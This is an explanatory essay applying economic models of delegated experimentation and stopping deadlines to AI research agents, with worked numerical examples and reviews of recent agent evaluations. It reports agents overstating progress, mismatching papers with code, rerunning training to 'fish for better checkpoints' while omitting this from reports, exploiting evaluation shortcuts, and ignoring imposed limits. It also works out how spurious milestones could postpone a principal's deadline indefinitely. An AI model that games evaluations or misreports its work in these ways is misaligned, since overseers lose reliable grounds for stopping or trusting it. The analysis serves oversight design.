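# Where models of delegated experimentation break down for AI research agents

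## What do models of delegated experimentation assume about the agent?

Models of delegated experimentation, which come from economic theory, describe a project of unknown value. One party pays for the project and another carries it out. The second party knows more about the chances of success and wants to keep trying for longer than the payer would. Economists use the models to work out what stopping rule the payer should set. They originally had in-house innovation and research grants in mind, but the description now also fits organisations that hand research to AI systems.

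In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. For each one, the system had six days, $3,000 in language-model credit, further credit for graphics processors, and a computer with open web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors graded the resulting papers and rejected both.

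Within the first ten hours, both systems had dropped their most ambitious targets. At the original deadline of 120 hours, each had a draft that its own automatic reviewer rated a "Weak Reject", a list of experiments it would run with more time, and well over half of its model credit left. The researchers had to decide whether to stop there, and this evidence could support either choice. They granted another 24 hours. One system spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three processors, and the method failed decisively.

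An AI research agent is a language model connected to a program that executes its commands on a computer. The model writes a command, reads the output that the program returns, and writes the next command. By repeating this loop for hours or days, the agent can take a study from plan to report with little human help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues used reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and submitted drafts for automatic review. They could also check their spending and the time remaining, and give parts of the work to subagents, which are further instances of a model with narrower jobs. A run is one continuous piece of such work, from launch to stop.

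### Principal, agent, prior and bias

Economics used the word "agent" before computing did. In the definition that Jensen and Meckling gave in 1976, one party, the principal, contracts with another, the agent, to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their definition to software. Here the principal is the person or organisation that pays for the research and can stop it.

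The principal and the agent each start with a prior, which is the probability, before any experiment, that the project is good. A good project can succeed, though it may take time, and a bad one never will. A stretch of work without success is therefore evidence that the project is bad, though not proof. Suppose that fifty of a hundred projects are good, and that a good one has an even chance of succeeding in its first week. After that week, 25 projects on average have succeeded. Of the 75 that have not, 25 are good, so the probability that one of these is good has fallen from one half to one third. Lowering the probability in this way is called updating on failure. Each further week without success lowers it again, until the money would do more good elsewhere. The probability at which a party wants to stop is that party's cutoff.

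The agent may know something the principal does not. Perhaps it has tried a related method before, or has read the code more closely, and so has sound reasons to put the prior at 80 in 100. By the same arithmetic, the empty week lowers its estimate only to two in three, so the two parties still disagree about the project after watching the same failures. The agent's better-founded prior is its private information, and it is the reason to give the agent any say over stopping.

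The principal can't simply ask the agent for that prior, because the two don't want quite the same thing. Each has a benefit-cost ratio, the net gain from working on a good project divided by the cost of the work, and bias is the gap between the two ratios. In the case that matters most here, the agent's ratio is higher, so the bias is towards continuing. Guo suggests, in slides for *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, that such a gap might arise in a firm because the principal's resources are expensive, the project is only one of her many responsibilities, or success would advance the agent's career.

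The principal and the agent disagree only while they are unsure whether the project is good, because the agent will continue at a lower probability of success than the principal will. Both would continue a project they knew was good and drop one they knew was bad. But while they are unsure, an agent with poor prospects has a reason to claim better ones, because the claim gets the agent more time.

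A software agent can diverge from its principal without having a career to advance or any other interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces part of the divergence to instructions that cannot state everything the principal cares about. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the agent values a proxy score alongside the firm's real performance and splits its computing capacity between the two. A theory of stopping depends on how the agent behaves when success becomes doubtful, and *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence. It tested whether five leading agents could forecast the budget they still needed and raise an alarm when they were unlikely to complete a task. The agents were consistently too optimistic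 and kept spending.

An optimistic agent looks biased towards continuing, but it continues because it overestimates the probability of success. The biased agent in the models updates its beliefs correctly and still wants to continue for longer than the principal does. A principal who sees only the spending cannot easily tell the two apart.

### Where the models come from

Two lines of work meet in these models, one about delegation and one about learning by trial.

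In economics, delegation means that a principal draws up a menu of permitted actions and a better-informed agent picks from it. *Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) credits the term to Bengt Holmström, who introduced it in 1978. No money changes hands over the choice, so the menu is the principal's only instrument. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who knows the local market better than headquarters does but likes to build an empire. A shorter menu limits his empire-building but makes less use of what he knows. When headquarters has a fair idea of how often each market condition occurs, and the manager wants to invest more than headquarters would like, always by the same amount, the usual solution is to let him invest any amount up to a ceiling.

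That solution depends on headquarters having such an idea. He and colleagues drop this assumption and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. Without this one assumption, the simple ceiling is replaced by a default action, a forbidden gap just above it, and a range of larger investments whose limits the principal sets partly at random.

Models of delegated experimentation represent learning by trial as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and does not know how well each one pays. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2008) says the problem appeals to economists because it captures simply the conflict between exploration, trying each machine to find the best, and exploitation, playing the one that already looks best. The version relevant here has two arms, a safe one that pays a known amount and a risky one that may be better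 or may be worthless. The only way to find out is to spend time on the risky arm, giving up the sure payoff meanwhile. For a laboratory, the risky arm is the research project, and the safe arm is whatever else the same money and processors would reliably produce.

Each pull of the risky arm gives the player information as well as a payoff. It therefore makes sense to stay with the risky arm for a while even when the next pull has a lower expected payoff than the safe arm. It also makes sense to give up eventually, and a player who gives up at the right moment will sometimes abandon a good arm. A stopping rule that never cuts off a promising project therefore wastes too much on hopeless ones.

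Economists then modeled several players using identical machines, each able to watch the others. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris opened this literature on strategic experimentation in 1999. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) made the problem much easier to work with by assuming that a bad risky arm never produces a payoff. The players' belief that the arm is good therefore falls steadily while no payoff arrives and jumps to certainty at the first one. One of the paper's examples is a new drug that is either highly effective or useless. Every failed treatment makes health authorities a little more doubtful, and a single cure convinces all of them that the drug works.

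In their model, each player learns as much from a neighbour's trial as from their own, so each would rather let the neighbour run the trial, and the group experiments too little. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, knew of no model in which strategic interaction among such players produced too much experimentation.

Guo (2016), in *Dynamic delegation of experimentation*, combined the two lines of work and reversed the concern, since her agent wants to pull for too long. The agent works a risky arm of this kind on the principal's behalf and knows more about it at the start. The principal's menu lists whole plans of action over time, such as "work until a fixed date and stop if nothing has succeeded by then", instead of amounts to invest. The best menu is a deadline that moves later with each success and leaves the agent free to stop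 before it.

### Why a model without payments suits an AI agent

Much of the economics of motivation relies on payments. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), for example, studies a principal who writes a long-term contract with an agent of unknown ability. She must motivate the agent to put in effort while the agent learns privately about the project. She can use payments to reward early success or to make it costly for the agent to overstate the project's prospects.

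A laboratory cannot use money to motivate a language model in the middle of a run. The agent has no salary or savings to lose, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how anyone could impose financial penalties on one. Developers do use rewards in training, and these shape how a model behaves later, but training normally happens before the run, and the organisation that pays for the run is often a customer with no part in training. The principal can still control which data and tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, and when it must stop. These limits form a menu in Holmström's sense. Guo's setting, in which the principal can only limit what the agent does, seems to describe an AI research agent better than it describes most human researchers, who are paid.

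These models fit AI agents only if the agents cannot ignore the limits placed on them. Kirgis and colleagues barred their agents from starting to write until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. One agent budgeted 42 hours for this phase but settled on a method after five. The agents also exceeded the conference's page limit. Running out of credits would have stopped them however they interpreted their instructions, so the theory's "restrictions" correspond much better to budgets and access rights than to instructions in a prompt.

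### Five assumptions

Guo's result depends on other assumptions besides the absence of payments. Her slides state that the principal has full commitment, meaning that the principal can bind herself now to a rule she may later want to break, and that both parties observe every action and every success. The two benefit-cost ratios are fixed, and the principal knows them. The model has a single agent, whose prior is the only thing hidden from the principal.

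These assumptions are ordinary simplifications for a firm and its employee, but some become doubtful when the agent is software. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticizes classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias, an assumption it calls unrealistic for AI systems. The table lists this assumption and the other four.

| Assumption | What the model takes for granted | Why an AI research agent puts it in doubt |
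|---|---|---|
| Successes seen by both sides | When a success occurs, principal and agent both see it and agree that it is one. | An agent can spend computing capacity on passing an evaluation without doing the work, as in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. |
| A principal who can commit | She sets the rule at the start and keeps to it. | Extending a run takes little more than a message, and Kirgis and colleagues did extend theirs when the drafts fell short. |
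| A known and fixed bias | The agent wants to continue for longer than the principal does, by a margin that she knows and that stays the same. | The agents that Lin and colleagues tested kept spending on tasks unlikely to succeed, while those of Kirgis and colleagues finished with most of their model credit unspent. |
| One agent | A single agent works on the project. | An AI agent can start subagents, and the principal can launch many copies of it on the same question. |
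| A mind closed to inspection | The principal can learn the agent's prior only from what the agent chooses to do or report. | People with the right access can read everything a language model writes during a run and can measure the activity inside its network. |

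## What is the best stopping rule when every assumption holds?

If all five assumptions hold, the best stopping rule is the deadline Guo derived. Under this rule, an agent with a low prior stops when it chooses, but one with a high prior has to stop sooner than it would choose to.

The following example uses illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of a real agent. A laboratory assigns an AI research agent to a project that may or may not rest on a sound idea. If the idea is sound, full-time work produces successes at a rate λ of 0.1 a day, or one every ten days on average. If it is unsound, no success ever comes. The laboratory and the agent both discount the future at a rate r of 0.01 a day, so a payoff tomorrow is worth about 1 percent less than the same payoff today.

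The principal's benefit-cost ratio η is 1 and the agent's is 3. A day of computing would earn the principal 1 unit of value on a safe alternative, while a day on a good project earns her 2 units on average, a net gain of 1. The agent values each success twice as much as she does, so the same day is worth 4 units to it, a net gain of 3. The agent's prior lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the principal considers every value in that range equally likely.

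### How belief falls without success

Write p for the probability that the project is good. Over a very short time, a good project has a small chance of succeeding, equal to λ times the length of that time, and a bad project has none. Keller and colleagues put these chances into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and found that while nothing succeeds, p changes at the rate

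dp/dt = −λp(1−p).

The first success raises p, the probability that the project is good, to one, because a bad project cannot succeed. Until then, p falls with each day that passes without a success. It falls fastest at p = 0.5, by about 2.5 percentage points a day, and slowly near zero and one, because someone who is almost sure needs a lot of evidence to change their mind.

The same rule is simpler when written in odds, the probability that the project is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Each day without success multiplies the odds by the same number, so after t days they equal the prior odds times e^(−λt). In the example, the odds halve about once a week, so a project that starts at even odds has about a one in five chance of being good after fourteen days without success.

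### When each party wants to stop

Suppose a principal must decide whether to fund a little more work, and will stop if it brings no success. While the work continues, she gives up the 1 unit a day that the safe alternative would have earned. A good project earns 2 units a day from one success every ten days, so a success is worth 20 units in itself. It also proves that the project is good, so she will keep it going and earn 1 unit a day more than the safe alternative offers. At her discount rate, that extra income is worth 100 units today, which brings the value of the success to 120 units. If p is the probability that the project is good, a success arrives at a rate of 0.1p a day, so the expected gain from continuing is 12p units a day. This exceeds the 1 unit she gives up as long as p is above 1/12, so her cutoff is about 8.3 percent.

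For the agent, the success itself is worth 40 units and the stream that follows is worth 300. By the same calculation its cutoff is 1/34, or about 2.9 percent. The general formula is

p* = r / (r + (λ+r)η).

A higher benefit-cost ratio lowers the cutoff, and a higher discount rate raises it. If the discount rate were 0.1 a day instead of 0.01, the principal would stop at one chance in three.

Almost all of this persistence comes from the value of information. Keller and colleagues compare the cutoff with that of a myopic player, who looks only at the immediate expected payoff. A myopic principal in the example would require p to be above 0.5, because below that the project earns less per day than the safe alternative. She would have no reason to start a project with a prior of exactly 0.5. The patient principal pays for more than three weeks of work on the same project, because she would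 learn from a success that she should carry on.

To turn a cutoff into a date, set the odds after t days equal to the odds at the cutoff, which are r/((λ+r)η), and solve for t. With p₀ as the prior, the preferred stopping time is

T = (1/λ) ln[ p₀/(1−p₀) × (λ+r)η/r ],

or zero if the prior is already below the cutoff. At a prior of 0.5 the principal wants to stop after 24.0 days without success and the agent after 35.0.

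The formula doesn't depend on Guo's assumption that a good project goes on producing successes forever, which is an odd description of research that aims at a single result. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Accelerator and Brake*, study a project that ends after a single payoff, and their preferred stopping time has the same form. The two expressions become identical if that payoff includes everything Guo's project would have yielded from its first success onwards.

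Subtracting the principal's date from the agent's gives the overrun that the agent would like:

(1/λ) ln(agent's η / principal's η).

The overrun doesn't depend on the prior or the discount rate. In the example it is 10 × ln 3, or 11.0 days, for every agent that the principal might face. For a project with a prior of 0.1, the principal would want 2.0 days of work and the agent 13.0. For a prior of 0.9, they would want 46.0 and 56.9 days. The overrun grows as successes get rarer. With a success rate of 0.05 a day and the same difference in benefit-cost ratios, it would be 22 days.

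### Why the principal cannot use the agent's report

Suppose the principal asks the agent for its prior and promises to apply her own preferred stopping time to the answer. An agent with a prior of 0.3 wants 26.5 days but would get only 15.5 by telling the truth. She would give 26.5 days to a project with a prior of about 0.56, so the agent reports that instead. In general, the agent does best by multiplying its true odds by three, the ratio of the two benefit-cost ratios. Agents with priors above 0.75 would need to claim more than 0.9 to get what they want. They would all report 0.9, and the principal could no longer tell them apart.

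If she divided the reported odds by three to correct for the exaggeration, the agent would exaggerate more. Whatever rule she uses to turn reports into dates, the agent will make the report that gets it the date it prefers among those the rule allows. She therefore controls only which dates are available, which is why this is a delegation problem.

The agent always wants the same number of extra days, much as the empire-building manager always wants the same amount of extra investment. A limit on days is therefore the natural candidate for the best stopping rule.

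But the principal has many more options than a list of dates. She could tell the agent to work at half effort, to stop after its second success, or to slow down once it has proved the project good. She could also let a coin toss decide between plans. Guo made this tangle manageable by showing that only two numbers matter for anybody's payoff under a given plan. One is the share of effort, with later effort discounted, that the plan puts into the project if the project is good. The other is the same share if the project is bad. Call them w₁ and w₀. With a prior of θ, a party's gain over the safe alternative, as a fraction of what the safe alternative pays, is

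θηw₁ − (1−θ)w₀.

Under the plan "stop on day 24 unless something has succeeded", w₁ is 0.93 and w₀ is 0.21, so a good project gets nearly all the effort it could use and a bad one wastes about a fifth of the total. The principal and the agent both judge plans by these two numbers, but the agent gives w₁ three times as much weight as the principal does. Since only two numbers matter, each plan can be treated as a point in a two-dimensional region, which let Guo compare a deadline with every alternative, including random plans.

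### Where the deadline falls

Suppose the principal has set a deadline and is considering moving it by a day. The change affects only the agents that the deadline stops, because the others would have stopped earlier anyway. She has to choose a single date for all the affected agents. Her gain from any plan is linear in the prior, as the formula above shows, so the best date for the group is the one she would choose for a project with the group's average prior.

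This pins down the deadline. Let θ* be the prior of an agent that wants to stop exactly when the deadline arrives. Every agent with a higher prior would like to continue past it. The deadline is right when the agent's preferred date at θ* coincides with the principal's preferred date at the average of all priors from θ* upwards. In the example that average is (θ* + 0.9)/2, and since the agent behaves like a principal with three times the odds, the condition is

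3 × θ*/(1−θ*) = (θ* + 0.9)/(1.1 − θ*).

The solution is θ* ≈ 0.364. The average prior above it is 0.632, and both methods give a deadline of 29.4 days.

If the principal gave the agent no say, she would stop every unsuccessful run on day 24.0, her preferred date for the average prior of 0.5. She can set a later deadline when the agent may stop early, because the least hopeful agents quit on their own and those that remain have better projects. How much later depends on the agent's bias. With no bias, the deadline would be 46.0 days and would never stop an agent that wanted to continue. If the agent's benefit-cost ratio were 9 or more, even the least hopeful agent would want at least 24 days, so letting it stop earlier would gain the principal nothing and the deadline would return to 24.0.

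The table shows what the rule does to projects with different priors in the example. All times are in days without a success.

| Agent's prior | Principal's preferred stop | Agent's preferred stop | Stop under the rule | Probability that the project is good at that stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 3% |
| 0.364 | 18.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 5% |
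| 0.632 | 29.4 | 40.4 | 29.4 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 46.0 | 56.9 | 29.4 | 32% |

Projects with priors below 0.632 get more time than the principal would give them if she knew what the agent knows, and projects with priors above it get less. The shortfall is largest for the most promising projects. A project with a prior of 0.9 still has almost a one-in-three chance of being good when the deadline ends it, and an informed principal would have let it run for another sixteen days. She accepts this because extending the deadline for that project would mean extending it for every agent that would claim to have one like it.

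In this example, the principal gains little from choosing the best rule. If she could see the agent's prior and impose her own stopping date, she would earn 37.8 percent more on average than the safe alternative pays. The optimal deadline earns her 36.5 percent more, letting the agent choose freely earns 36.1 percent more, and stopping every unsuccessful run on day 24 earns 35.8 percent more. The figures are close because, near the best date, the expected gain from an extra day roughly equals the expected loss, so stopping a few days early or late makes little difference. Once the agent's benefit-cost ratio goes above about 3.5, complete freedom earns her less than the fixed date does, and at a ratio of 10 it earns only 32.7 percent more than the safe alternative.

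### When a plain deadline is not the best rule

Guo proved that the deadline is optimal under a condition on the distribution of priors. Write f(θ) for the density of that distribution, meaning how common agents with a prior near θ are, and f′(θ) for its slope. For every θ up to θ*, the condition requires

agent's η / (agent's η − principal's η) ≥ (3θ − 1) − θ(1−θ) f′(θ)/f(θ).

The condition holds in the example, where the left side is 1.5. The density is flat, so the last term is zero, and the right side never exceeds 0.09.

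A plain deadline can fail to be the best rule when the density drops steeply, so that agents with slightly higher priors are much rarer than agents with slightly lower ones. Suppose the principal forbids the agent to stop after day 13 and before day 20. An agent that wanted to stop on day 14 now stops on day 13, which helps the principal because the agent would have run too long. An agent that wanted to stop on day 19 now continues to day 20, which makes its overrun worse. When both kinds of agent are about equally common, the gap does more harm than good. If the first kind is much more common, the gap does more good than harm, and the principal can do better than a plain deadline.

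The condition fails only if the density drops sharply. At a prior of 0.3 in the example, the density would have to fall by more than 7.6 percent for each additional percentage point of prior. A smaller bias raises the left side and makes the condition easier to meet. All of this assumes that the principal knows the distribution. He and colleagues derived a worst-case rule for a principal who doesn't know it, in a setting with a single choice and no learning over time, and that rule has a forbidden gap of this kind.

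### How the principal runs the rule

The principal can apply the deadline without asking for anyone's prior. Guo describes a running estimate that the principal can update using only what both parties see. The estimate starts at θ*, here 0.364, and the principal lowers it by the usual formula while nothing succeeds. The agent may continue or stop while the estimate is above the agent's cutoff of 1/34, but must stop when the estimate reaches 1/34, on day 29.4.

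She uses the agent's cutoff rather than her own because the running estimate describes the agent with a prior of θ*, the least hopeful agent still at work on the last day. That agent is ready to quit at 1/34. The others are more hopeful, and she compares the average over all of them with her own cutoff.

A breakthrough permanently raises the estimate to one, so the deadline disappears. In the version of the model where a bad project can also succeed occasionally, each success raises the estimate by less and postpones the deadline by a set amount, which makes it a sliding deadline.

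### Why the principal doesn't want to change the rule later

Guo showed that, under the same condition on the distribution of priors, the rule is time-consistent, meaning that at every point the run can reach, continuing to follow the rule is still the best thing the principal can do. What she learns during the run never gives her a reason to extend a run she had promised to stop, or to stop one she had promised to leave alone.

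Suppose a run has reached day 24 without a success. If the principal had learned nothing from the agent's behaviour, her estimate for a project with an average prior would just have reached her cutoff, and she would want to stop. But an agent with a prior below 0.25 would have quit by now, so she can infer that this one's prior is at least 0.25. Averaged over the agents that could still be working, the probability that the project is good is 10.9 percent, which is high enough for her to let the run continue.

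By day 29.4 that reassurance is gone. Imagine a thousand such projects with priors spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. About 330 have priors below 0.364, and the agent has either succeeded or given up on each of these. Of the 670 with higher priors, about 423 are good, and about 401 of those have succeeded by the deadline. That leaves 269 projects without a success, of which about 22 are good. The average remaining project has a one in twelve chance of being good, exactly the principal's cutoff. She doesn't want to grant more time, even though stopping now means 22 false stops, runs that would have succeeded if she had let them continue.

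She would like to keep the better projects among the 269 going, but every agent still at work either wants to continue or is indifferent, so any offer of extra days attracts all of them. The deadline already makes use of whatever she could learn by watching who quits.

An agent that stops early reveals its prior. If it gives up on day 13.0, it must have started with a prior of 0.1, and the principal learns that she would have preferred to stop it on day 2.0. She can't get those eleven days back, and with the probability down to 1/34, she doesn't want to add more.

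Hörner and Skrzypacz give a much simpler example of this logic. An expert knows the best moment for a decision-maker to act, which is equally likely to be any time between 0 and 1. The expert wants her to act later than that by a fixed amount, say 0.2. If the best moment is 0.3, the expert waits until 0.5 and then tells her to act. She realises she has missed the best moment, but she acts at once because that is the closest she can still get to it. If the expert is still silent at 0.8, she knows the best moment lies between 0.6 and 1. The average of that range is 0.8, so she acts without waiting for the expert. She gets the outcome she would have chosen if she could have committed in advance, without needing to make any commitment.

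The argument depends on the direction of the bias. If the expert wanted her to act too early, she could work out the best moment from the advice and wait for it. The expert would foresee this and stop giving honest advice. The result also reverses in Guo's model when the agent wants to stop experimenting too soon. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the principal would then later want to break the best rule, so she can't carry it out unless something binds her to it.

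## Can the principal tell a breakthrough from apparent progress?

In the example, the principal can drop the deadline after the first success only because an unsound project never succeeds and both parties agree on what counts as a success. Research results are rarely that clear. If a new training method beats its baseline on a benchmark, the method may be better, the run may have been lucky, or the evaluation code may contain an error.

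Guo's rule can still work when bad projects sometimes show the same signs of progress as good ones. It can fail when the agent produces or reports those signs itself, as AI research agents usually do.

### Milestones that bad projects also reach

A milestone is a sign of progress that is more likely in a good project but can also occur in a bad one. Suppose the laboratory's project reaches milestones at a rate of λ₁ = 0.2 a day if it is good (one every five days on average) and λ₀ = 0.05 a day if it is bad (one every twenty days). Both parties see every milestone and agree on the two rates.

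A quiet day still counts against the project. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, give the belief equation for two arrival rates. While nothing arrives, the probability p that the project is good changes at the rate

dp/dt = −(λ₁−λ₀)p(1−p).

With these numbers, the odds halve every 4.6 days without a milestone. Each milestone multiplies the odds by λ₁/λ₀, which is four here, and it then takes two halvings, or 9.2 days, for them to fall back to where they were. The deadline is the day on which the principal's running estimate reaches a fixed level, so a milestone moves it back by

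ln(λ₁/λ₀) / (λ₁−λ₀),

or 1.386/0.15 = 9.2 days. The extension is the same for every prior and every cutoff, and it doesn't matter whether the milestone comes early or late. If bad projects never reached milestones, λ₀ would be zero and the extension infinite, which brings back the deadline that disappears at the first breakthrough.

The extension for each milestone is always longer than the average wait for a milestone in a good project and shorter than the average wait in a bad one. Here it is 9.2 days. A good project reaches a milestone about every five days, so its deadline tends to recede, while a bad project reaches one about every twenty, so its deadline gets closer. A deadline that starts 20 days away ends a bad project after 37 days on average and ends only about one good project in twenty. The noise causes some mistakes, but under Guo's conditions the sliding deadline is still the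 best rule.

### A deadline that never arrives

Suppose the project is bad and the agent adds spurious milestones that the principal can't distinguish from real ones. She grants another 9.2 days for each milestone, so once the total exceeds 0.108 a day (1 divided by 9.2), the deadline moves back faster, on average, than time passes. A bad project produces 0.05 milestones a day without any spurious ones, so adding one every 17 days is enough to exceed that rate. At 0.15 milestones a day, with the deadline 20 days away, 22 in 100 such runs will by chance go so long without a milestone that they reach the deadline and end, while the other 78 never stop.

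An agent can report false progress without fabricating any results. Suppose a milestone means passing a daily test, and a useless method passes 5 percent of the time by luck. If the agent runs the test three times a day and reports only the best result, the useless method passes on 14 percent of days, and these false passes start to push the deadline back.

If the principal knew about the inflation, she could treat it as more noise. If she knew that bad projects reached 0.15 milestones a day and good ones 0.2, she would grant only 5.8 days for each milestone, and a bad project's deadline would approach again. She would learn very slowly, though, because evidence against a bad project would build up about twelve times more slowly than with honest milestones. The rule fails when the agent produces milestones at a different rate from the one she assumes.

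An agent like the one Guo describes would limit the damage from a false breakthrough, because it has correct beliefs, knows which milestones are spurious, and gains nothing from a project it knows is hopeless. In the original example, where one success lifts the deadline, this agent could fake a breakthrough on the first day but would still stop at its own cutoff of 1/34. The principal would then earn as much as if she had let the agent choose freely, which is 36.1 percent more than the safe alternative instead of 36.5 percent. A stronger bias would increase the loss, and she might also act on the false result after the run.

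An agent that counts its own spurious milestones as real doesn't have this brake. Those milestones raise both its estimate and the principal's, so neither party reaches a cutoff. It therefore matters a great deal whether an agent that misreports its results still has an accurate estimate of its own.

### How reliable are agents' reports?

The largest body of evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), in which scientists chose papers they had written and each agent had to carry out a follow-up study and write it up. Nine agents each attempted fifteen of these tasks. The language model GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times, starting with an integrity check that covered, for example, whether the numbers traced to recorded outputs and whether the code used the method described. Only 21 submissions passed this check, and none met the scientists' full standard.

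*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) broke all 540 judgments down into their individual criteria to test whether such failures are fabrication, as commentators have tended to describe them. Overt cheating was rare. The judge found hard-coded results in about 1 percent of the relevant checks, and code taken from elsewhere in about 1 percent. Mismatches were much more common. The agent's paper failed to match its code in 52 percent of the checks on that point, and numbers could not be traced to their source in 38 percent. Many discrepancies were small, such as a claim of 400 training epochs where the logs showed 320, or of ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

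The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 matched the result that the paper described and 53 did not. Forty-seven of those 53 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers came from a wrong source. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but in the files that number was the duration of one step in seconds.

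These look like the errors of an agent that has lost track of its own record, which is the dangerous case for a stopping rule. How dangerous they are depends on whether they tend to make a method look better than it is. If misplaced numbers make a method look worse as often as better, they add noise to the evidence without steadily pushing the deadline back. The labels record where each number came from but not whether the mistake helped or hurt the method, so they can't show how dangerous these errors are.

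The agents also differed widely. OpenAI's astra-6 passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, and the judge found no mismatch between its papers and its code. For six other agents, it found mismatches in 56 to 84 percent of checks. The judge was also from OpenAI, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the OpenAI agents still had the fewest failures. The new judge was more lenient, passing 12 of the 30 submissions compared with the original judge's 6. A principal who estimates her milestone rates with one judge and then switches to another would therefore be using the wrong rates.

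One of their results helps the principal. Longer runs had worse integrity scores, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for the agent and the task. So they found no sign that a longer run in itself makes an agent's reports less reliable.

Selective reporting is harder to excuse as noise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new way of training a language model further. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Both models struggled, and both repeated near-identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. The transcripts show that both had identified this as a way of falsely inflating the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns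 as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns in passing for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. When Epoch AI excluded gains that fell outside the task and compared methods at similar training times, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent.

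Whatever the cause, this behaviour undermines a sliding deadline. Picking the best of several runs can only make a method look better, and in both cases the agents did it when they were making little real progress. It therefore mainly raises the rate at which bad projects reach milestones, which is the rate the principal most needs to know.

A high score can mislead even when the agent reports it accurately. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), reviewers examined 252 of the best solutions that agents had found to AI research tasks. Sixteen exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, more than five times the number that contained a novel approach. When an agent scores well on tasks like these without using standard techniques, the principal should consider a loophole more likely than a discovery.

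Earlier systems did worse, although the tests differ too much for a fair comparison. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that fabricated or invalid experimental results turned up in about 80 percent of the cases inspected for the benchmark MLR-Bench in 2025. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) reported a small test in which an agent ran without any checks and none of its claimed successes had evidence behind them.

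### Rules for an agent with private evidence

Economists have asked whether a principal can design a rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile for an agent. Escobar and Zhang design such a rule without payments, as a laboratory would have to. In their model, the principal must decide whether to invest in a project, and the agent learns about its quality over time. Any signal that arrives shows for certain whether the project is good or bad, but only the agent sees it. The two start with the same prior, but the agent would invest at once, while the principal would rather wait for good news.

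If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported good news, the agent would report it on the first day. So she waits after the report before investing, and the wait is shorter for later reports. Suppose she invests 5 days after a report made today, but 4.5 days after one made tomorrow. Learning for one more day then delays the investment by only half a day, and the agent may discover that the project is bad and avoid a loss. With the right schedule of delays, the agent gains nothing by lying.

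The drawback is that both parties sometimes wait to invest in a project that the agent already knows is good. The longer the principal wants the agent to keep learning, the longer the initial delays must be. She may therefore prefer to set a date on which she will invest even without news. Escobar and Zhang contrast this with Guo's model, where everyone sees the good news and the project can go ahead at full scale immediately.

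The scheme requires no payments, but it does require an agent that dislikes waiting. It suits an agent biased towards finishing early, such as one that would rather declare a method ready than keep testing it. For an agent biased towards continuing, an extension is a reward for reporting good news, and a delay before stopping is no penalty. If reporting a milestone earns more time, an agent that hasn't reached one can get the same extension by falsely reporting that it has.

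In the example, the principal would lose far more by ignoring reports than by trusting them. Suppose she could not see successes and ran every project for a fixed time whatever happened. With an average prior of 0.5, the project would yield exactly as much as the safe alternative, and she would lose the whole gain that a well-informed agent brings even when it chooses its own stopping date. So she has good reason to use the agent's information if the agent is well informed.

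*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) shows that payments change the problem. In the paper, a firm hires a scientist to develop a drug. Everyone can see a success, but before that the scientist may privately obtain a favourable finding that only a viable drug can produce, such as a promising microscope reading. He can hide a real finding or fake one.

A scientist with a finding is more confident of success, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep him working. The firm therefore has a reason to cut the bonus after a good report, which gives the scientist a reason to keep quiet. Li proves that an optimal contract can do without reports and tie the success bonus only to the date. The bonus rises during a research stage, then drops to a constant level so low that only a scientist with a finding will keep working. The firm can then infer whether he has a finding from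 whether he continues, similar to how the principal in Guo's model learns from the agent's decision to quit.

The possibility of faking has almost no effect on this result. A false report would earn the scientist only the lower bonus, which is not worth working for without a finding. Li shows that the firm would gain nothing from being able to verify findings, because the scientist could still hide them.

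None of this applies to an unpaid agent that wants more time. Good news gets that agent a longer run instead of a lower bonus, so it has no reason to hide good news and a strong reason to fake it. A laboratory can't use Li's bonus schedule in the middle of a run. The conclusion about verification also reverses, because the problem with this agent is faked findings, which verification prevents.

### Asking the agent how confident it is

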